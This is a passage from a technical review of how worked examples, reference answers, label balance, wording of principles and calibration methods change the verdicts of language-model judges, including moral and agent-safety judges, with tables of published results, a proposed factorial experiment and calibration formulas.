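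Their experiments were slightly different because they gave the judge a reference answer to the same question it was marking. Five judges scored answers from 1 to 5, first without a reference answer and then with one labelled as worth 5 points. Between 35% and 49% of the scores changed, depending on the judge and the dataset. On the FLASK dataset, GPT-4o changed 45.6% of its scores. The researchers didn't run identical prompts twice, so we don't know how many scores would have changed by chance. However, writing the scores as Roman numerals changed only 15.9% of GPT-4o's scores on FLASK. That figure includes any changes due to chance, so chance probably explains little of the reference answer's effect.

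These changes were mostly for the better. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.553 without a reference answer and 0.634 with one, although the second figure comes from a majority vote over three runs, which may account for some of the gain. A high flip rate can therefore mean that the prompt gave the judge useful information. A reference answer shows the judge what a good response to this question contains, much as Case 4a shows it how to treat evasion.

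When Li, Dou and colleagues supplied a poor reference answer, worth between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the new answer a similar score. A shift towards 3 is case-specific, because it raises the scores of bad answers and lowers those of good ones. It also resembles copying labels in classification more than learning, because a weak answer to a question doesn't make the next answer weak.

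It is hard to predict which way such an example would move a moral judge. Suppose the prompt showed another reply to the friend's wife, an outright lie that her husband was faithful, with the verdict "reject". The tactful message might then seem dishonest because it resembles the lie, or it might equally seem honest by comparison.

### High, low and unrelated reference examples

A scored example from a different question is closer to an ordinary worked case. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested such examples on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of them correct. About a quarter of the questions concern safety, where the judge should favor the answer that refuses a harmful request. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three.

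For each question, the researchers picked another question at random, had the judge score one of its answers, and put that answer and its score in the prompt. The example was either a correct answer ("high"), a wrong one ("low") or one of each. In another condition, the example came from a different category, such as a mathematics problem in a prompt about safety. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a high example, 73.8% with a low one and 72.4% with one from another category. When the researchers had the judge score every answer eight times and averaged the results, accuracy was 81.5% without an example, and no type of example changed it by more than 0.2 percentage points.

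These small differences suggest that the type of example barely matters for picking the best of four answers, but it may still have a larger effect on the scores. If an example raised all four scores by one point, the winner would stay the same unless the scores hit the top of the scale. Such a shift would mostly not show up in this test, but it would matter for a judge that approves or rejects single answers. An example could also raise accuracy by spreading the scores out enough to break ties, without reversing any of the judge's preferences. About a fifth of the questions ended in a tie for first place when there was no example.

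Lail and Markham's design also hides the effect of a single bad example. They randomly chose a separate example for each question, so their result averages the effects of good and bad examples over 1,753 questions. When a developer uses one prompt for every case, any distortion from its example affects all the verdicts.

The finding that an unrelated example worked as well as a related one may not carry over to other kinds of judging. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) describes an experiment in which McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing examples for a model that judges whether documents are relevant to a search query. They concluded that the examples should come from the same query as the document being judged. Both findings can hold if examples serve different purposes in the two tasks. A sample score mainly shows how to use the scale, and almost any answer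 can do that. A relevance judge has to learn what counts as relevant to a particular query, and documents for another query can't show that. A moral judge with a vague principle is probably more like the relevance judge. An example about used cars may teach it how readily to reject, but not whether silence counts as deception.

### Opposite results on different rules

When a judge applies several principles, each with its own examples, the examples can improve its verdicts on one principle and worsen them on another. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) as judges of regulatory compliance in chatbot conversations. The criteria were privacy, human oversight, manipulation, transparency and prompt injection (text meant to make a model ignore its instructions). The judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and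 Dussert compared the answers with a key that outside experts have not yet validated.

Adding five worked examples per criterion raised overall agreement with the key by 11.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B. Qwen3 1.7B's overall agreement fell by only 0.2 points, even though it rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection and fell by 30 on human oversight.

The test had only 44 cases, or about nine per criterion. Dussert estimates that the true margin of error for a single criterion is close to 30 points either way, so the fall on human oversight could be chance, while the rise on prompt injection is harder to attribute to chance. The overall gains are also small compared with the other instabilities in the study. Asking the same four questions in a different order, without any worked examples, lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement by 11.2 points. The whole collection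 had 49 cases, too few for 25 examples and 44 fresh test cases, so the examples must have come from elsewhere or overlapped with the test. If a judge saw a case with its answers before ruling on it, some of the gain did not come from learning.

The opposite changes in Qwen3's agreement with the key don't establish that the examples shifted its verdicts differently in different cases. Each criterion had its own examples, so these were separate changes to separate prompts. Agreement also doesn't reliably show whether a judge became stricter or more lenient. Without examples, Qwen3 found too many violations in the prompt-injection cases. If the examples made it more lenient on every criterion, its agreement could rise on that one and fall wherever it had already been too lenient. Comparing the number of violations it found on each criterion with and without the examples would show whether this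 happened.

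## Do worked examples move verdicts more than the wording of the principles?

The answer depends on how the wording changes. A developer can reword a principle but keep its meaning, make it stricter or more lenient, or reverse which of two values it puts first. A good judge would ignore the first kind of change and follow the other two. The published results suggest that unbalanced examples can change more verdicts than rewording that keeps the meaning, while a plainly stated priority changes more verdicts than examples that illustrate it. But no experiment has compared all of these on the same judge and the same cases.

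### Rewording with the same meaning

Weng and colleagues tested judges of AI agents (language models that take actions for a user, such as running code). Each judge read a policy and a record of what an agent had done, then returned "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, including deceiving a third party, sharing user data without authorisation and failing to refuse a clearly unethical request. Many of these safety cases also raise moral questions.

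A language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. The first changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The second used synonyms, so a clause saying that the agent must not share private information without verified authorization now said that the agent was "prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". The third put the exception first, so the same clause said that sharing is acceptable with verified authorization and a violation without it. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as the strength of the obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict when the evidence is unclear. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged.

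The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Jitter has been subtracted from the figures for rewording, but not from those for the switch from a strict to a lenient policy.

| Judge | Jitter | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception first | All three rewordings | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
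| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The paper's abstract reports that rewording has an effect of up to 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's figure for moving the exceptions, but Gemini's figure for new sentence structure is slightly higher, at 10.4%. Gemini also often failed to return a readable verdict after a rewording, and counting those failures as flips would raise its overall figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

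Some of the flips may be defensible. The original clause forbids unauthorised sharing but doesn't quite say that authorised sharing is acceptable, while the version that puts the exception first does say so. A flip can also be an improvement. In the paper's example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge called the refusal unsafe under the original clause but safe when the exception came first.

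Rewording also changed verdicts on cases where human labels agreed. On these clear cases, the excess over jitter was between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four small judges, not much lower than on the ambiguous ones. Different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two judges, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped for either one flipped for both. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the small judges under this policy but the most affected under a second one. A developer therefore can't assume that a wording that is safe with one judge will suit another.

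*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rewording changed the verdicts of 25 judges on 880 items. The study reworded the instruction that sets the judge's task, such as changing "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?", rather than a moral principle. Each judge received both versions twice, so the study could compare how often its verdicts agreed across wordings with how often they agreed when the same wording was repeated. The difference between these two rates is the share of verdicts that changed because of the rewording, beyond the judge's normal variation between runs.

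| Task | Judges with usable results | Agreement lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 24 | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 20 | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 |

The coherence figure is high mainly because a five-point scale leaves more room for small changes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five scores into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. For verdicts with two options, rewording typically caused a loss of 3 to 7 points, close to what Weng and colleagues found for safety policies.

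Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss under two points as unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing some of the results. They also grouped judges by company when estimating the uncertainty, because judges from the same company probably share weaknesses. Only the losses on coherence and factuality were reliably above two points. Nobody independent confirmed that the paired instructions mean the same thing, although the pairs are simple enough for readers to check.

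### What subtracting jitter can hide

Subtracting jitter is necessary, but it can make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose that a judge approves a case with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. One verdict from each wording will differ with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two verdicts from the same wording differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, which average $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. The excess is therefore

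$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-p(1-p)-q(1-q)=(p-q)^2 .$$

The excess is the square of the change in the probability of approval, so rewording that raises the probability from 40% to 60% produces an excess of only 4 percentage points. A switch from certain rejection to certain approval would produce an excess of 100 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a general version of this formula, and they decline to interpret any result where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The squaring also matters for AI feedback, which can use the judge's probabilities as training targets, because an average excess of 1 point could mean that rewording moved the probability of approval by 10 points in every case.

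Rewording caused no excess flips in GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier judge in the experiment by Weng and colleagues. This suggests that stronger judges largely ignore rewording. Weng and colleagues still classed the judge as "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the meaning. But that percentage doesn't allow for jitter. Three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning, and between half and two-thirds of the cases with ambiguity labels were clear. If the judge's flips were pure noise, spread evenly over cases and rewrites, 30% to 40% of them would fall into this category anyway, so the 31% is not evidence that wording affected the judge.

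The finding of no excess flips has a weakness too. Weng and colleagues took the majority of three runs as the judge's original verdict. If they compared each reworded verdict with that majority, they overcorrected for jitter. A judge that returns one verdict 90% of the time disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of runs, but a new run disagrees with the majority of three only 12.2% of the time. Rewording would then appear to make such a judge more stable even if it had no effect. This error can't exceed half the jitter, or about 3 points for GPT-5.6-sol, so the judge could still be slightly sensitive to wording.

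### Making a principle stricter

Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, covering the same six kinds of conduct. Under the strict version, sharing any user data is unsafe unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if there is significant harm. The judge was also instructed to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, and to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases under the lenient one.

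Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of each judge's verdicts on 200 cases. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". This fits a uniform shift towards leniency but doesn't prove one.

In the table, the lenient policy's smallest effect is about three times the largest effect of any harmless rewording, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that judges react to changes in strictness and to harmless rewording "with comparable strength". The claim better fits a subtler change the researchers also tried, replacing phrases like "must not" with "should avoid". After subtracting jitter, this changed between −2.5% and 6.1% of verdicts, about as many as the harmless rewordings did. The instruction about doubtful cases may therefore account for much of the lenient policy's effect. A developer who wants a more lenient judge should probably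 say what to do with borderline cases instead of relying on a softer verb.

The right number of changed verdicts is harder to determine. The cases come from ASSEBench, an agent-safety benchmark that gives each case one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The researchers call a case ambiguous if the two labels differ. A judge that matched the human labels under both standards would change its verdict on exactly those cases. If half of the 200 cases were ambiguous, as in the researchers' main sample from this benchmark, that judge would change 50% of its verdicts. Claude Haiku changed too few verdicts by that measure and DeepSeek too many. The 50% figure is only a rough guide, because the experiment's policies may not match the standards that the human labellers used.

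### Reversing a criterion

If a judge follows its rules, reversing a rule should reverse its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by clinicians. They kept the conversation and answer the same and had a language model write a criterion with the opposite meaning. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether the answer met each version of the criterion.

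The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs when a Gemma model had written the answers, and in 32.2% when a Llama model had. In most of the other pairs, the judge decided that the answer failed both the criterion and its opposite (82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama).

The judge may have leaned towards rejection, or some of the paired criteria may not have been true opposites. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that asks for the correct dose and one that asks for an incorrect dose. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they also found that the judge was poor at telling whether an answer met a criterion. In a separate test, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

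These results come from one small model. Weng and colleagues found a larger response to strictness, which suggests that better judges do use their policies. With a small judge, however, a developer can't assume that the principle has any effect. An easy way to check is to reverse the principle and run the judge again on a few obvious cases. If it gives the same verdict on the forged nursing reference when instructed to approve harmful deception, it isn't applying the principle.

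### Stating a priority or illustrating it

The most direct comparison between principles and examples comes from moral dilemmas. For *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) had two language models write 1,730 dilemmas, each a conflict between two defensible values: truth and loyalty, the individual and the community, the short term and the long term, or justice and mercy. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess, which favours truth, or keep his secret, which favours loyalty.

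The researchers tested 20 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model first recommended an action without guidance. The researchers then prompted it to favour the value it had not chosen. The prompt either stated the priority, for example that loyalty is more important than truth, or showed one, five or ten solved dilemmas in which the agent always acted on that value. The prompts with examples also told the model to follow the preference they showed. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model reversed.

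| Model | Stated priority | One example | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1 | 13.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8 | 11.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 19.5 | 40.0 |

Going from one example to five helped most models, but going from five to ten had mixed effects. GPT-4o barely changed (39.3% and 40.0%), while Qwen2-72B fell from 28.3% to 18.7%.

Yuan and colleagues think examples had less effect because the model has to infer the preference before applying it. An example can also be interpreted in more ways than a stated priority. If the sister urges her brother to confess, the lesson could be that truth outweighs loyalty, that wives deserve to know about affairs, or that people should admit their mistakes. The same difficulty may explain why most models in the kidney study learned so little from 20 of a person's choices.

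The results for examples are harder to interpret because the design always changed the value and the label of the right answer together. Within each pair of values, the first action always served the first value and the second action the second value. Examples that favoured loyalty therefore always gave the second action as the right answer, and the loyal action in the new dilemma was again the second one, Action B. A model that had only learned to choose B would appear to have learned to favour loyalty.

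Simple copying is less likely because the printed template shows only the chosen action in each example, without the letter A or B or the rejected alternative. If the researchers filled it in that way, the examples contained no letter to copy. Even if the models did have a habit of choosing B, it would have made the examples look more effective than they were. The flaw therefore doesn't undermine the finding that a stated priority worked better, but it leaves open how much the models learned about values from the examples.

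The percentages also need careful interpretation because they count only cases in which the prompt went against the model's first choice, so full compliance would be 100%. In ordinary use, a judge would already agree with many of its principles. For example, models with consistent answers chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, so a principle that puts truth first could change few of their verdicts, compared with nearly all for a principle that puts loyalty first.

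When told which value to put first, the models almost always complied if the conflict was between truth and loyalty, but only about 60% of the time if it was between the individual and the community. Without guidance, they also tended to favour the community, so a developer whose principles put the individual first should test whether the judge follows them.

In the same study, the researchers asked each question in four ways, either as a choice between two actions or as a yes-or-no question about preferring one of them, with the actions in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice changed at least once on 17.3% of the dilemmas, and Llama-3-70B's on 22.3%. On these dilemmas, the form of the question had less effect than a set of examples, which had less effect than a stated priority. This is only a rough test of rewording, because the versions also differed in answer format and in the order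 of the actions, and the researchers did not measure jitter.

### Detailed instructions or more examples

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) varied both the detail of a judge's instructions and the number of worked examples. The judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compared two responses so that its verdicts could be used to train another model. The basic instructions were essentially to say which response was better, while the detailed ones resembled the guidelines given to human raters. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human preferences.

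| Instructions | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Basic | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |

Harmlessness is the task closest to moral judgment, and it is the only one on which examples helped. Adding two examples to the basic instructions raised agreement by 2.7 points. (The paper's text puts the best prompt's gain at 1.7 points, but its table implies 2.7.) Detailed instructions raised agreement by only 0.7 points without examples, and added nothing once the prompt had two examples. The judge compared 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses per task, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The gain from examples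 is therefore probably real, but the gain from detail could be chance.

The gain from examples also didn't appear when the judge had to reason before answering. With detailed instructions and reasoning, agreement on harmlessness was 70.1% without examples and 69.2% with two.

On summaries, examples mostly lowered agreement, and using eight lowered it by 7.6 points. To check whether they had chosen a bad example, Lee and colleagues ran ten trials, each with the basic instructions and one randomly selected example. The best trial reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example, so a better single example probably would not have helped much. But they report only the best trial, which doesn't show how much the results varied or how much a bad example could lower agreement. They did not repeat these trials on harmlessness.

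The experiment is also a weak test of majority-label bias, because the judge saw each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the two results. If the examples made the judge favour the answer "1", this would help one response in the first order and the other response in the second, so most of the bias would cancel out. The table measures how much examples improve the judge's comparisons.

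### The results side by side

The table below lists the main results. Only rows with the same unit and similar cases can be compared, even roughly.

| Change to the prompt | Judge and material | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reworded | Four small judges, agent safety (Weng and colleagues) | 1.1 to 7.6 | % of verdicts changed, minus jitter |
| Policy reworded | GPT-5.6-sol, agent safety (Weng and colleagues) | −0.8 | % of verdicts changed, minus jitter |
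| Instruction reworded | 25 judges, four non-moral tasks (Bellibatlu and colleagues) | 3.4 to 18.1 | % of verdicts changed, minus jitter |
| Strict policy made lenient | Five judges, agent safety (Weng and colleagues) | 32.0 to 70.5 | % of verdicts changed |
| Criterion reversed | Qwen2.5-7B, medical answers (Bagaria and colleagues) | 16.8 and 32.2 | % of verdicts reversed, all of which should be |
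| Opposite priority stated | Three large models, moral dilemmas (Yuan and colleagues) | 71.0 to 83.1 | % of choices reversed, all of which should be |
| Opposite priority shown in examples | The same three models and dilemmas (Yuan and colleagues) | 40.0 to 44.1 at best | % of choices reversed, all of which should be |
| Instructions made more detailed | PaLM 2 Large, harmlessness (Lee and colleagues) | +0.7 | points of agreement with humans |
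| Two examples added | PaLM 2 Large, harmlessness (Lee and colleagues) | +2.7 | points of agreement with humans |
| Two approvals in four made three | Llama-3.1-8B, video questions (Ahmad and colleagues) | at least 30.5 | % of verdicts changed |
| Examples reordered | 15 models, classification and mathematics (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 2.0 | standard deviation of accuracy, in points |
| Examples replaced | 15 models, classification and mathematics (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 2.3 | standard deviation of accuracy, in points |

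The evidence that label balance can matter more than harmless rewording of the principles comes from the video-question judge. It changed at least 61 of 200 verdicts when approvals rose from two to three of the four worked examples. Rewording changed far fewer verdicts in every agent-safety judge, and random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

Llama-3.1-8B was not good at its task, though, and a weak judge might be sensitive to any change. *JudgeSense* offers a partial check because it includes a Llama 3 model of the same size. With rewording, that model lost 11.4 points on factuality, 7.2 on relevance and 5.8 on preference, all well below 30.5. It lost 33.2 points on coherence, which uses a five-point scale. So label balance seems to affect this kind of model more than rewording does when the verdict has two options. But this compares different tasks and probably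 different versions of the model, and the unbalanced examples in the video experiment differed from the balanced ones in more than their verdicts.

No comparable study exists for a frontier judge. Rewording the principles had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts. Unbalanced examples might have almost no effect either, but nobody has published a test of that.

Yuan and colleagues tested stated priorities and examples on the same models and dilemmas, which strengthens their evidence that stated priorities have more influence. But their models are out of date, and newer ones may infer more from examples. The experiment also tested each against the model's own preferences, not against the other. A prompt that puts truth first but includes four examples in which loyalty wins would be a harder and more realistic test, since developers often revise a principle and forget to revise its examples.

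Changes to the worked examples and changes to the wording of the principles have no natural common scale. Going from two approvals in four examples to three is one step in label balance, but no amount of rewording corresponds to one step. A researcher can make either effect look larger by choosing a more extreme change, such as making all four examples approvals. A developer most needs to know how much verdicts vary across the wordings and example sets that someone might reasonably have used.

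### An experiment that could settle it

A factorial experiment would answer this question. It would vary the wording of the principle and the choice, order and label balance of the examples, and give the same moral judge a prompt for every combination.

Balance is the hardest to vary separately, because replacing an approval with a rejection usually means replacing the case. The experimenter could avoid this by writing two versions of each example. In the nursing reference example, the assistant could either write the false reference, which is correctly rejected under the principle, or offer to describe the user's real experience, which is correctly approved. The topic stays the same, and although the assistant's answer changes, the example changes much less than if the whole case were replaced.

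One possible design would have:

- ten wordings of the principle that independent readers agree are equivalent
- twenty sets of four topics for the examples
- three label balances, with one, two or three approvals
- four orders, produced by moving the last example to the front each time, so that every example appears once in each position

This gives 2,400 prompts. With 50 new moral cases, the judge would return 120,000 verdicts. Rerunning a random tenth of these with identical prompts would measure jitter. The experimenter should include many example sets, even if that leaves fewer test cases. With only six sets, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between sets would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. With twenty, it would run from about 0.6 to 2.1 times.

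The outcome to analyse is the log-odds of approval, which can be written as

$$\ell_i = \mu + c_i + \sum_f \left(u_f + d_{i,f}\right) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $c_i$ is the effect of case $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the jitter. The sum runs over the four features of the prompt. For each feature $f$, $u_f$ is the shift that its current version causes equally in every case, and $d_{i,f}$ is the additional shift in case $i$. A full analysis would also include combinations of features, such as order and label balance.

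Each feature's share of the unwanted variance is then

$$\text{share}_f = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_f)+\operatorname{Var}(d_f)}{\sum_g\left[\operatorname{Var}(u_g)+\operatorname{Var}(d_g)\right]+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)} .$$

The formula leaves out $c_i$ because the judge is supposed to respond to differences between the cases. The following results are invented to show how to read such an analysis.

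| Source | Variance from uniform shifts | Variance from case-specific shifts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.02 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Choice of examples | 0.05 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Order | 0.03 | 0.12 | 15% |
| Label balance | 0.25 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Jitter | – | – | 8% |

In this example, the choice of examples matters most overall, but label balance has the largest effect on how lenient the judge is. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds could remove most of the effect of balance but very little of the effect of choice. Some of the variance due to choice may be legitimate, and the experimenter could identify this part by asking people beforehand which examples ought to affect which new cases.

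Variance shares depend on the range of versions tested. If the experiment included prompts with four approvals and no rejections, the share for label balance would rise. The results should therefore include flip rates, net of jitter, for specific changes such as going from two approvals to three. Some commercial models don't provide probabilities, so the experimenter would have to estimate their shifts from the verdicts alone, which takes more runs.

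Two further sets of prompts would connect the experiment to the earlier studies. One would replace the principle with a strict and a lenient version, to confirm that the judge responds to a real change in the rules. The other would state a priority, such as honesty over loyalty, and pair it with examples that follow or contradict it. The experimenter should also vary which word or letter stands for approval, to separate a preference for a value from a preference for a label. The experiment would need several judges, including at least one frontier model, because Weng and colleagues found that the effects of rewording varied with both the judge and the policy.

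## Can calibration remove the effects?

Calibration can remove a bias that the prompt adds equally to every case, if the developer can estimate its size, but not a shift that affects only some cases. The methods below differ in how they estimate the bias, which they then correct for in the judge's probabilities. (Statisticians also call a model calibrated when its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. That is a separate goal, and a judge without this bias can still be overconfident.) The early evidence comes from classification tasks, not from judges.

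### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration method keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the new case with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should find both labels equally likely. With one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. To correct for this bias, the method divides each label's probability for a real case by its probability for "N/A".

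Let $p(y)$ be the judge's probability of verdict $y$ for the new case, and $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ its probability for the content-free input. The corrected probability is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_v p(v)/p_{\text{cf}}(v)} .$$

Suppose a judge gives the content-free input "N/A" a 0.7 probability of approval and a new case 0.6. Calibration divides the case's probability for each verdict by the corresponding probability for "N/A", which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for approval and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for rejection. Rescaling these to add up to one gives approval 0.39, so the verdict changes from "approve" to "reject". In log-odds, the method subtracts the value for "N/A" from the value for the case: $0.41 - 0.85 = -0.44$. With two verdicts, this is the same as raising the cut-off for approval from 0.5 to 0.7.

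Zhao and colleagues' own formula passes the two quotients through a softmax function instead of rescaling them. This always gives the same verdict as rescaling, but the probabilities are flatter. If the judge is neutral on "N/A", an approval probability of 0.99 becomes 0.88. Rescaling is therefore the better choice for a developer who trains a model on the judge's probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's outputs for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. The largest gain in their results table was for the biggest GPT-3 sorting texts into 14 topics without examples, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. With four film reviews as examples, the smallest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. Its standard deviation across example sets fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points, so the choice of examples still mattered a good deal.

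Prompts with a single example are a rough test of whether calibration removes majority-label bias. Zhao and colleagues write that in three out of four cases, calibration removed the drop in accuracy between no examples and one, but their results table is less favourable. Before calibration, adding one example lowered the smallest model's accuracy on four of the six classification datasets. After calibration, the loss disappeared on one, shrank on two, and grew from 10.8 to 17.0 points on the fourth.

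### Two other ways to estimate the lean

Calibrating with "N/A" can miss a bias that comes from the subject matter. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked the open model GPT-J to label random English words as hateful or neutral, and it favored neither label. When they drew the random words from a set of tweets collected for hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the set had nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets.

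Their method, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the unlabelled texts that the model has to classify, until the string is as long as an average text. It repeats this 20 times and averages the model's probabilities:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid \text{random text}_j).$$

It then divides by $\bar p(y)$ instead of $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$. Moral cases might need this, because words like "affair" and "gambled" could push a judge towards rejection whatever the assistant did.

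Domain-context calibration raised macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The condition closest to a judge with principles used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, with written instructions on three sets of tweets. There, domain-context calibration produced a smaller gain, from 64.1 to 68.1, and contextual calibration lowered the score to 56.7. Without the instructions, domain-context calibration raised the score from 58.5 to 71.9. Written instructions may already provide some of the improvement that calibration would, at least in a model trained to follow them.

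Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, avoided artificial inputs altogether. Their method averages the model's probabilities over a batch of $M$ real cases,

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i),$$

and divides by the result. It requires no extra runs of the model, and about ten unlabelled cases were enough for good results. The average can also be updated as new cases arrive. The paper describes the correction both as dividing by the average probability and as subtracting the average log-probability. These give slightly different cut-offs, but both move the cut-off towards the middle of the batch.

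Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 classification tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The table shows average accuracy and the smaller model's accuracy on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Calibration | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% |
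| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% |

After batch calibration, changing the choice or order of examples hardly changed accuracy on one further test of whether one sentence follows from another. This is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, not how often verdicts flipped.

### When "N/A" has a right answer

The older methods did badly on QNLI because the content-free input wasn't neutral. Zhou and colleagues explain that when the question and answer are both "N/A", they look like a match, so the model leans towards "yes" and calibration wrongly treats this as a bias.

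A judge that compares answers with a reference has the same problem. If a developer replaced both the reference and the answer with "N/A" in the video-question judge's prompt, the two would match, so "Yes" would be correct.

Moral principles can cause it too. Under the principle in the small judge prompt, any answer that doesn't help with harmful deception should be approved. "N/A" deceives nobody, so a judge that follows the principle should approve it. Suppose the judge approves it with probability 0.95. Contextual calibration would then raise the cut-off to 0.95, and the judge would reject the surprise-party cover story even if it assigned a 90% probability to the story being harmless. The better the judge follows its principle, the more damage the correction does. Random words from the cases are not obviously safer, since a scrambled list of words deceives nobody either.

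A developer could try to write the principle without a default, or use as the content-free input a case that reviewers agree is equally defensible to approve or reject. But such a case would have content, and the judge might respond to it.

### Why calibration can't reorder cases

With two verdicts, all three methods approve a case if $p$ is above some cut-off $t$, and they differ only in how they choose $t$. Calibration therefore doesn't change how the judge ranks cases by acceptability.

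This correction undoes a uniform shift, but it can make matters worse if the shift is case-specific. Suppose a new example about a marriage lowers the log-odds for the case of the friend's affair by 1.2 and leaves two other cases unchanged. The last column shows each case's log-odds after subtracting the batch average, which the new example lowers from 0 to −0.4.

| Case | Original prompt | New example | After batch calibration |
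|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful message to the friend's wife | 0.5 (approve) | −0.7 (reject) | −0.3 (reject) |
| Cover letter that exaggerates enthusiasm | −0.3 (reject) | −0.3 (reject) | 0.1 (approve) |
| Evasive reply about a colleague's job | −0.2 (reject) | −0.2 (reject) | 0.2 (approve) |

The new example changed one verdict, and calibration changed the other two without restoring the first. A larger batch would reduce the effect on the unrelated cases. But no single cut-off could restore all three verdicts, because the affair now ranks below the other two.

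How much calibration helps therefore depends on which feature of the examples caused the change. The video-question judge's errors suggested that label balance mostly moves the cut-off. The difficult examples in the toxic-language experiment also made a model worse at telling the two kinds of post apart, which moving the cut-off wouldn't fix.

### A lean or a high base rate?

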